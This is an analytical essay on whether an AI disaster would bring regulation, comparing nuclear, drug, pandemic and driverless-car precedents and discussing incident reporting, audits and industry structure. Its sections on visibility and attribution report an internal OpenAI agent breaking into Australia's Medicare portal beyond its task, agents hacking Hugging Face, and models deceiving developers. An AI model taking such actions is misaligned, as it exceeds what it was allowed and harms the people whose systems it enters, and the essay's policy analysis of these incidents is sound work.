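The six cases are famous largely because something changed after them, so they make disasters look more influential than they are. Suppose ten out of 100 serious accidents change their field. If people later remember nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the accidents they remember will have changed their field, compared with a tenth of all the accidents.

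The term "warning shot" makes this problem worse. The writer Gwern complains that its definition is circular in practice, because people use it to mean whatever event would convince them of a risk. Under that usage every warning shot works, because events that don't work aren't counted. Birkland has similarly revised his theory of focusing events. He now thinks their effects depend much more on circumstances than he first suggested, and that an event may change nothing.

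Nuclear reactors had serious accidents before Three Mile Island in 1979. In January 1961 a power surge and steam explosion at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, killed all three workers on duty, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Brief History of Nuclear Accidents Worldwide* recounts. In 1966 some of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit. The owner repaired it, ran it on and off until 1972 and then retired it. That accident came during the ordering boom of the late 1960s and did not stop utilities from ordering more reactors. Three Mile Island was a larger meltdown, but it also happened after orders had collapsed, when opponents of nuclear power were well organised.

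Medical research had a similar run of scandals, which AI Impacts includes in its catalogue. In 1964 the public learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings, and more hospitals set up committees to review research, but no national law followed. In 1971 and 1972 it emerged that researchers had deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis at Willowbrook in New York, and that others had for decades withheld treatment from hundreds of black men with syphilis in Alabama. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, which led to ethics boards at every institution that received federal money for research on people. The 1964 scandal may have helped lead to that law, though someone judging it in 1970 would have called it a failed warning.

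A fairer test would start with every disaster, including the forgotten ones. Nobody seems to have done this for technological accidents, but *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did it for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated the change in each country's average rating from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They then compared this change with how many hazards the country had suffered in the first period, and how severe they were by that country's usual standards.

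About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe hazards did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. Chile and Japan had both suffered far more deaths than usual, yet Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely changed. The study has clear limits, since governments rated themselves and eight years is a short time in which to see reform. Other researchers have found some links between hazards and better policy in similar data. Storms also differ from reactor accidents because no company can be blamed for them. Still, the result suggests that a typical disaster changes much less than the famous ones did.

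### COVID-19: a slow and partial response

People who doubt that an AI disaster would lead to reform usually point to COVID-19. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum. The essay argues that governments could have gained a lot of protection by stockpiling masks, testing wastewater for new diseases and cleaning indoor air, but have done surprisingly little of this.

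Official assessments of pandemic preparedness are mixed. In May 2026 an independent expert group concluded that "the world is not safer from pandemics" (GPMB, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, 2026). In *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm*, published the same year, the World Health Organization (WHO) answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the world was better prepared. It thinks preparedness has improved in many ways, but the progress is fragile and uneven.

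The main international response to COVID-19 was a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted on 20 May 2025. It cannot take effect until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the medical products that companies develop from them. African countries insist that access to pathogens be tied to a share of the benefits. Negotiators began their ninth formal meeting on the annex in November 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The target is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*), which would be seven years after the pandemic began, compared with five months for the Chernobyl treaties. But those treaties mainly asked governments to share information about accidents, whereas this one also has to settle who gets scarce vaccines.

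The suspected laboratory leak also drew a slow response. In 2023 AI Impacts recorded "no significant policy changes" on gain-of-function research after COVID-19, which was fair at the time. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that when Trump ordered the 2025 pause, he implied that such research could have caused the pandemic. The funding ban followed in 2026. A disaster that seems to have had no effect on policy after three years may still change it after six, especially if a new government takes up the issue.

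The two responses also differed in cost. Restricting a small field of research saved the government money, whereas preparing for a pandemic means paying every year for equipment that may never be used. COVID-19 is therefore better evidence that governments neglect expensive precautions than that they ignore disasters altogether.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Researchers who study AI warning shots have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock:

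- An international body already exists, with technical experts and enough standing to bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' political interests point the same way.
- A workable solution is ready.

The five conditions come from comparing Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. Chernobyl and the ozone hole met all five and quickly led to treaties. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and exposed problems that the United States could fix at home, so it led to no treaty. COVID-19 spread worldwide, and the WHO already existed, but governments disagreed about the cause and competed for vaccines.

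A list will fit the cases it came from, so it needs testing on another one. The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a good choice because it damaged only American waters and so fails the condition about borders. The spill still led to international rules. In November 1990, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a convention on preparing for oil spills. In March 1992, they amended the main treaty on pollution from ships to require double hulls on new tankers.

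The spill met most of the other conditions. The agency had existed for decades, everyone knew whose oil it was, and shipbuilders already knew how to make double hulls. Governments' interests converged partly because the American law of 1990 applied to foreign tankers that called at American ports. Shipowners elsewhere had to adapt whatever their own governments thought, which made a common standard more attractive. Cross-border harm is therefore not essential if the industry is international and a country with a large market regulates first.

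The condition about political interests is the hardest to use for prediction, because it is difficult to tell whether governments' interests are close enough before they sign a treaty. In 1985, few people would have expected the Soviet Union to accept a duty to report its own nuclear accidents.

### Which disasters does AI resemble?

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, another LessWrong post, argues that an AI company that caused a major disaster would face a harsh reaction. It responds to people who expect governments to shrug off an AI disaster as they did COVID-19. Pandemics are natural, the post argues, so they leave nobody to punish except a few failing institutions, while an accident at a technology company would give the public and politicians someone to blame. Its main precedent is Three Mile Island, which it says led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic.

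That precedent is weaker than the post assumes, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident. The post also predicts that the response would resemble the one to September 11, with new agencies and larger intelligence budgets. But that response expanded the government's use of technology, which fits poorly with the claim that AI research would shrink. A commenter makes the related point that civilian reactors faced heavy regulation while nuclear weapons programmes largely escaped it. Governments could similarly restrict the public's access to AI but let the leading laboratories continue.

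Defenders of the COVID-19 comparison can reply that an AI disaster might be as hard to explain as the pandemic. Another commenter imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, after which some experts blame an AI system that hacked the controls and others blame terrorists, human hackers or an accident. A year later the evidence points to AI, but the public is unsure and the news has moved on. The post's author answers with a scenario in which a famous company sells an AI agent that then kills people in plain sight. Both scenarios are possible, so the argument depends less on whether AI disasters are man-made than on whether people could quickly agree on who or what caused them.

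Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raise a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, written for the book's website in August 2025. They argue that a clear disaster would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. The public would therefore learn about the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that the real problem was bad people and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes a similar point by listing "backlash" among its criteria for a useful warning. The event has to make people hostile to further AI development, not just frightened of whoever misused it.

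The historical cases support part of this argument, since the anthrax letters led to far more research on dangerous germs. But they also suggest that a law does not have to match the disaster that helped pass it. Thalidomide helped Kefauver require proof that drugs worked, although its effectiveness as a sedative had never been the problem. Mad cow disease probably helped opponents of genetically modified crops. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this possibility, noting that the United States responded to September 11 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. A disaster caused by a weak AI could help pass a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one. It could just as easily help people who wanted a larger military AI programme, so it matters a great deal who has a plan ready.

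David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, doubts that a disaster is needed. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he argues that the usual precedents are a poor guide because politicians could wait for those disasters without clearly risking their own lives, as with an unsafe drug or a reactor in another state. In his view, AI could kill everyone, including politicians, so leaders who understood this would treat it like a possible war. He prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union at least professed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

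The nuclear comparison is also the best reply to Krueger. Governments that understood what a bomb could do responded by building one, partly because they feared that an enemy would do so first. Then the Baruch Plan failed, and both superpowers built thousands more. Krueger could answer that an AI, unlike a bomb, might escape control and turn on the country that owns it, so winning the race would not make the winner safe. But that would restrain only leaders already convinced that they could lose control. Some of Krueger's readers doubt that an abstract argument can convince those leaders, because they think people rarely change their minds about a danger until they have seen or felt something frightening. One suggests that a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

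## Visibility and attribution: would an AI disaster be seen and traced?

On 19 June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody in Australia noticed. The government found out only because OpenAI emailed it 83 days later. Chernobyl's fallout set off alarms in Sweden within two days, and photographs could show what thalidomide had done to a baby's limbs. Some AI disasters would be just as obvious, but others could stay hidden until the company responsible looked for them and decided to disclose them.

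### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then got into Medicare's statistics portal and took both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

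The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the problem. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it, and the news took 9 more to reach the top of the government:

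$$54 + 29 + 9 = 92 \text{ days}.$$

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first but should have spoken up much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Australia had no system that could detect the agent as Sweden's alarms had detected radiation.

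The prime minister's department (PM&C) conducted the official inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that AI developers are best placed to see how their models behave, and that OpenAI's disclosure had been too slow and badly handled. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident.

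OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. To find these incidents, it was searching about 50 petabytes of records with around 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few outsiders could do that even if OpenAI gave them the data. Anthropic found three incidents of its own by going back through old tests after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026)). The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard companies look, so a rise could reflect more careful searching rather than worse behaviour by agents.

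The government moved quickly once the Medicare breach was public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 10 November, about seven weeks after the news broke, he accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations and promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A bill is due in parliament in 2027. This response fits well with Slovic's idea of an accident as a signal. Nobody was hurt and there was nothing to photograph, but Australians had learned that an AI agent could break into a government system without anyone telling it to.

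That reaction still depended on OpenAI's email. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution after the disclosure. A company that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed now has more reason to keep quiet, unless the law requires it to report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the victims, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)).

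### When a computer failure disrupts daily life

An attack on a computer network becomes visible when it interrupts something people use. In May 2021 criminals locked some computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did not damage the pipeline, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol across the region. Three weeks later the US government ordered major pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 customers for a few hours but drew little public attention outside Ukraine.

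People would notice the long blackout that Hinton predicts, but they might not know that AI had caused it. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and early accounts did not establish whether the attackers had used AI.

Slower harms are harder to see, especially if they are less distinctive than thalidomide's injuries. If AI made online fraud 10% more common, most victims would have lost money anyway, and none could tell whether they would have been defrauded without AI.

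### Tracing harm to a culprit

To blame someone for an AI disaster, investigators have to establish four things:

- **AI's role.** Someone used AI, and it made a difference to what happened.
- **The model.** A particular company's system was involved.
- **The instructions.** Either a person asked for the harmful act, or the system did it unprompted.
- **The fault.** The developer, the user or the operator (the organisation running the system) should have prevented it.

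Suppose investigators have an 80% chance of settling each point once they have settled the ones before it. Their chance of settling all four is then $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$.

Governments do not always need all four. Evidence that AI made a difference may be enough to pass general rules for the technology, but to withdraw a product, they need to know which one was involved. The instructions given to the AI may matter most in determining what kind of response follows. If a terrorist requested the harm, politicians can treat it as an attack, as they did after September 11. If nobody requested it, they are more likely to examine the company's safety practices, as they did with the operator of Three Mile Island.

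The Medicare breach was unusually easy to trace because OpenAI had built the agent, given it the task and run it. OpenAI apologised for its models' actions and its own response (OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026)). Even so, it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). Many crimes require intent, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. The inquiry therefore suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable steps, which is much easier than proving that anyone had intended the agent to break in.

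### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The harm was visible, but the role of AI is still disputed. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that includes AI, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, sourced to US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

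Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

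These accounts can all be true. If, for example, old intelligence listed the school as a military building, human planners using the same intelligence might have chosen it without any AI. So the use of AI in targeting doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. Choosing 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds, but many teams can check targets at once, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on the school. Still, if AI let commanders choose targets faster than their staff could check them, it contributed to the deaths even if the software made no mistake.

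The developer held nearly all the evidence in the Medicare case, but at Minab the military holds it, and the developer apparently can't see what its own model did. The Pentagon is investigating its own forces' strike, and outsiders can't examine the classified records. As a result, the public can still be unsure, nine months after a terrible and widely known event, whether it was an AI disaster.

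### A pandemic started with AI help

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help could kill far more people and be even harder to trace. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and with an AI-assisted pandemic they would also have to find the culprit and work out what AI had contributed. Examining the pathogen might not help, because one designed with AI could look like one designed without it, or like a natural virus.

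The best evidence would probably be the culprit's conversations with a chatbot, but these may not survive. AI companies don't keep every conversation indefinitely, and they may keep one longer only if their safety systems flagged it as dangerous. A conversation that got past the safeguards might never have been flagged. The culprit could also have divided the work between several accounts and models, or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without any company having a record. A company that found the conversation might prefer not to disclose it.

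With luck, police can still discover that an attacker used AI. On 1 January 2025 a soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and within a week police announced that he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet. So even with a full transcript, people may still argue that the attacker could have managed without AI.

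Governments might act before that argument is settled. After COVID-19, the US government restricted gain-of-function research based on a suspicion, and governments could restrict AI on similar grounds. But gain-of-function research was a small field with few defenders, and an AI company accused of helping to cause a pandemic would have much more money and influence to dispute the evidence.

### Waymo's cars

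Driverless cars are the best evidence that an AI system's failures can be easy to see and to attribute. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

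The usual difficulties in tracing AI harm hardly arose. The cars carry Waymo's name and have many cameras, and other people on the road can film them. There was no driver to blame, and Waymo both develops the system and operates the cars. California already had the power to restrict them, and could do so narrowly enough for Waymo to keep operating on city streets, where it was providing more than half a million rides a week.

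Waymo's competitor Cruise had fared worse after a more serious accident. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, though the high cost of the business also contributed. The video made the accident easy to understand, but Cruise controlled the video, so regulators partly depended on the company for evidence even though the crash happened on a public street.

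These cases show that governments will restrict AI over a single injury, or none, when the facts are clear. They also show how visibility can distort a government's priorities. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. It doesn't settle whether the cars were safe around a police roadblock, so California may well have been right. But passengers who switch from a Waymo to a more dangerous human driver and then crash will get much less attention, as did Americans who crashed when they drove instead of flying after September 11.

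Most frontier AI is harder to observe than a car. An agent working inside a computer network has no equivalent of a number plate to identify it, and its victim may not know it was there.

### How much would reporting deadlines help?

Several laws and proposals would make AI companies report incidents. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes the strictest deadline, which would give companies at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to tell a government agency. Ortega bases this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. New York will require a report within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A bill in Congress would allow seven days.

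The table applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, as though OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August and had to report it.

| Rule | Status | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | Proposal | 24 hours | 13 August | 55 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | 7 days | 19 August | 61 |
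| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| What OpenAI did | Voluntary | None | 10 September | 83 |

Any of these rules would have helped, but choosing 24 hours over 15 days moves the deadline by only two weeks, while OpenAI may have taken nearly eight weeks to find the breach. California's deadline and Ortega's both run from discovery, so a company that does not check on its agents has nothing to report. The rules therefore also need to require companies to monitor their agents.

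The definition of an incident matters even more. California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, and it requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it under that law. Any report would have gone to the Californian authorities, who might not have told Australia.

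Ortega's definition is much broader. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident is any event, including a near miss, that weakens a claim in that argument. If a company had claimed that its agent could not break into outside systems, a harmless break-in would count. A rule like this might have helped the nuclear industry in 1977, when other plants were not alerted to the near miss at Davis-Besse. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, and the Medicare agent was internal. The paper notes that companies could write similar arguments for internal systems.

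Australia plans to require companies to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, ABC News reports. The rule would cover the type of incident Australia experienced. The government has promised "rapid" notification but has not yet given a deadline. AI systems often do small things that nobody intended, so a definition this broad could produce a large number of trivial reports, and the regulator would need a way to pick out the serious ones.

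Reports to a government also may not inform the public. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as nuclear operators are with INPO, but a disaster that only officials know about cannot change public opinion.

### Records and independent investigators

Investigators can trace what an AI agent did only if somebody kept a record. A useful log would show which version of a model was running, who gave it instructions, what it did on other computers and when. Aircraft carry flight recorders for a similar reason, and regulators require airlines to fit them. AI logs can include people's private conversations, so requiring companies to keep everything for years would intrude on privacy more than flight recorders do. It also wouldn't cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

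Even with a complete log, investigators may not be able to tell why a model acted as it did. Ortega points out that researchers cannot yet reliably extract the reasons for a model's output from its internal workings. Investigators would have to rerun the system under different conditions and see when the behaviour recurs, which requires access to the same model. Ortega would therefore give a government agency extensive access to the model, including some access to its internals, along with the company's documents and test results. The agency could then order every relevant company to fix the problem, including those that had not yet had an accident.

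In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while a separate agency regulates the airlines. The board can therefore criticise the regulator, as the Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC after Three Mile Island. An AI agency that both wrote the rules and investigated accidents would find it harder to admit that its rules had failed. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Before anything goes wrong, an auditor could check whether a company is watching its agents, but annual audits cannot replace an investigator who can demand the records the day after a disaster.

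## Industry structure: who would resist, who would gain and what could be replaced

Germany could close its reactors because coal plants and imported electricity could replace them. AI has more than a billion users, who rely on it for tasks ranging from writing software to getting medical advice, and no single product could replace it for all of them. A government that tried to switch AI off would therefore face much more opposition than Germany's did. It could instead stop companies from training stronger models while leaving existing ones running, so that users would lose nothing they already had.

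| | US nuclear power, 1979 | US drug industry, 1962 | Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Dozens of utilities | Dozens of firms with new drugs | 14 institutions | A handful of leading developers |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas | Older drugs, for many illnesses | Safer experiments, for some purposes | Other models; human labour, for some tasks |
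| Organised rivals | Fossil-fuel companies | Few | Scientists who opposed the work | No close equivalent |
| Sunk investment | Very large, in plants with one use | Moderate, in research and trials | Small | Very large, in chips and data centres with several uses |
| Ease of copying | Very hard | Easy for a chemist, but patents and approvals get in the way | Possible for a skilled laboratory | Trivial once a developer publishes the model |

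### What a slowdown would cost

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what the government wants to stop. If it withdraws one company's model, most customers can switch to another's. If it withdraws every model, a business that has cut its staff and reorganised around AI agents can't quickly return to working without them. If it only forbids stronger models, people can keep using the ones they already have. After Three Mile Island, support for new reactors fell, but most Americans opposed closing those already running. Voters could easily make the same distinction between new and existing AI models. However, stopping new models would do little about a danger from an existing one.

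Investors would lose much more than users from a ban on stronger AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. These valuations mostly reflect the profits that investors expect from future models, so a ban could wipe out a huge amount of shareholders' wealth. The money spent on chips and data centres is already sunk, but their owners could still use them to run existing models, so a ban would leave less equipment idle than cancelling a half-built reactor does.

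### Who would take the part of the miners?

Fossil-fuel companies and mining unions were well placed to exploit Chernobyl because they sold a substitute for nuclear power and already had ties to politicians. The closest equivalent for AI is organised labour, since AI often replaces human work. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. But they were bargaining over their own jobs and did not try to stop AI development. Most American programmers, whose work AI has changed much more, don't belong to a union.

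Publishers and record companies are better organised. Several have sued AI companies for using their work without permission, and some have sold them licences to use it. A publisher that earns licence fees from AI has a reason to want higher fees but not a smaller AI industry, whereas coal companies had no such stake in nuclear reactors.

The rivals that gain most from an AI disaster may be other AI companies. If one developer's model caused a disaster, a competitor could offer a safer one and support rules that it already met, much as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs once it had alternatives to sell. This would encourage politicians to reshape the industry rather than shrink it. Chip makers would probably resist a general slowdown because they sell to all the developers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has already spent the year disagreeing with Anthropic's Dario Amodei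 about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

Without a rival industry to sustain it, opposition to AI after a disaster would depend more on public anger, which can fade. Politicians could use that anger to pass laws if they acted quickly, and AI companies seem to expect them to try.

### Planning for the day after

Accounts of AI companies preparing for a catastrophe and a public revolt spread in October 2026. They come from Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), which Axios published on 9 October. Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through such scenarios. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

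OpenAI told Curi that it runs preparedness exercises but does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Much of Curi's account relies on unnamed sources, so it is better evidence of what the industry fears than of how likely a disaster is.

The planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI but struggle to do so. Many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI construction, and people have already downloaded many open-weight models. Some Democrats want to pause advanced AI or ban superintelligence, but the party is divided. A bill to require a kill switch on advanced systems has support from both parties and some of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

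Most of the companies' effort goes into educating members of Congress. Curi writes that executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to shape the proposals that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. In Kingdon's terms, they are working on the policy stream before the policy window opens. Kefauver's bill was also ready when thalidomide became news, but he was the drug industry's opponent. If the most detailed plan available after an AI disaster comes from AI companies, they will probably find it acceptable.

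### A few developers and a leak

Few companies can train a frontier model, because it takes enormous numbers of chips and scarce expertise. Their small number makes them easier to regulate. A government can gather all the leading American developers in one room, just as the NIH could write to all 14 institutions affected by its 2014 pause.

Open-weight models weaken this control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards. Once thousands of people have copied the file, nobody can recall it the way governments could remove thalidomide from pharmacies.

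The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is eight months, and a closed model can first help someone carry out a dangerous attack in January. Anyone could then download a model with the same ability in September. Rules that cover only closed models would delay the danger by those eight months, which is useful if people spend the time strengthening their defences.

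A pause on training stronger models has a different weakness if only the leading companies stop, because the others can catch up and a less cautious developer may then take the lead. The followers might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders' methods and model outputs. But a government could not count on this, so a pause that covers only the leaders is hard to sustain for much longer than the others need to catch up.

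A criminal can also combine models from different companies. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, whose findings Curi reports. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so cutting the hacker off from Claude would probably not have prevented the theft.

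Amodei argues that open weights shift some power to whoever has the most chips, because people still need hardware to run the models. The cost of hardware would limit someone who wanted to run a million agents, but it is much less of an obstacle to a criminal who needs only one copy.

Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals think the only way to counter malicious use of these models is with AI. If they are right, a disaster caused with an open-weight model could increase demand for the leading companies' products.

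### Would one company's accident hurt the others?

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies face a similar collective risk, because a single disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to a new "AI winter", a long period of little investment. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though the company did not fund the research.

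Politicians seem to treat AI companies as a group. Australia responded to OpenAI's Medicare breach by planning a regulator for AI developers in general. In Washington, AI leaders as a group are becoming a "monumental political liability", according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026).

Customers and regulators can tell companies apart when they have enough information. When California suspended Cruise's driverless cars in 2023, Waymo's stayed on the road. An AI company might therefore gain customers from a competitor's accident while also facing new rules because of it. Utilities had little chance to gain customers this way, since few of them competed for the same ones.

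A shared reputation can also discourage safety spending. Suppose an accident would cost five companies $20 billion each, and one of them could make it 10 percentage points less likely by spending $3 billion. The precaution would save the industry $10 billion on average, but the company paying for it would save only $2 billion. That company would lose $1 billion on average, so it would have no financial reason to take the precaution unless the others contributed or a regulator required it.

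Trout adds that good intentions would not be enough, because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each of $n$ developers has an independent chance $p$ of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 14% for three developers and 40% for ten. Real developers use similar tests and hear about one another's results, so their mistakes are not independent. But the calculation still shows why a few careful companies can't make the industry safe by themselves.

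AI companies already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. Competition is a large part of the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Such competition gives a company a reason to improve, but also to keep its best safety techniques to itself. Competition law is another obstacle because a court could treat an agreement to slow down as collusion. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own.

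The nuclear industry's history also shows that shared exposure does not always lead to self-policing. A 1975 change in the law made reactor owners pay towards damage from one another's worst accidents, but they did not create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) until after Three Mile Island. Trout suspects that this liability was too easy to ignore because owners would pay only after an accident. They later began paying premiums in advance to a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. But Three Mile Island had already frightened them, so we can't tell from the timing how much the premiums mattered.

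Companies that share a reputation may also protect it by hiding problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out. Other reactor owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Trout cites this as an example of companies policing each other, but ending the case also kept information from the public.

The nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, whereas AI executives warn that their technology could end civilisation, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. AlgorithmWatch considers these warnings a way to distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Whatever the motive, a company that has spent years predicting a disaster would struggle to claim afterwards that it was unforeseeable.

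### An insurer as inspector

Trout proposes that an insurer do some of INPO's work. Insurance can make accidents more likely because a company may take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer more than offsets this effect, for example by inspecting the company and charging lower premiums when it is safer.

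Trout expects the benefit to be largest for catastrophes. Competition already pushes AI companies to fix everyday errors, such as invented facts, because customers notice them, but preventing a disaster that may never happen wins few customers.

A company also has too little reason to prevent damage that it could never afford to pay for. If an accident has probability $p$ and does damage $H$, a company with assets $A$ expects to pay at most

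$$p \times \min(H, A).$$

If the damage is $500 billion and the company has $50 billion, it bears only a tenth of the expected cost. Insurance could not fill that gap, because commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion by Trout's estimate. That is 4% of the damage and about 1% of the valuation Anthropic was reportedly seeking. Most of the benefit of insurance would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspections.

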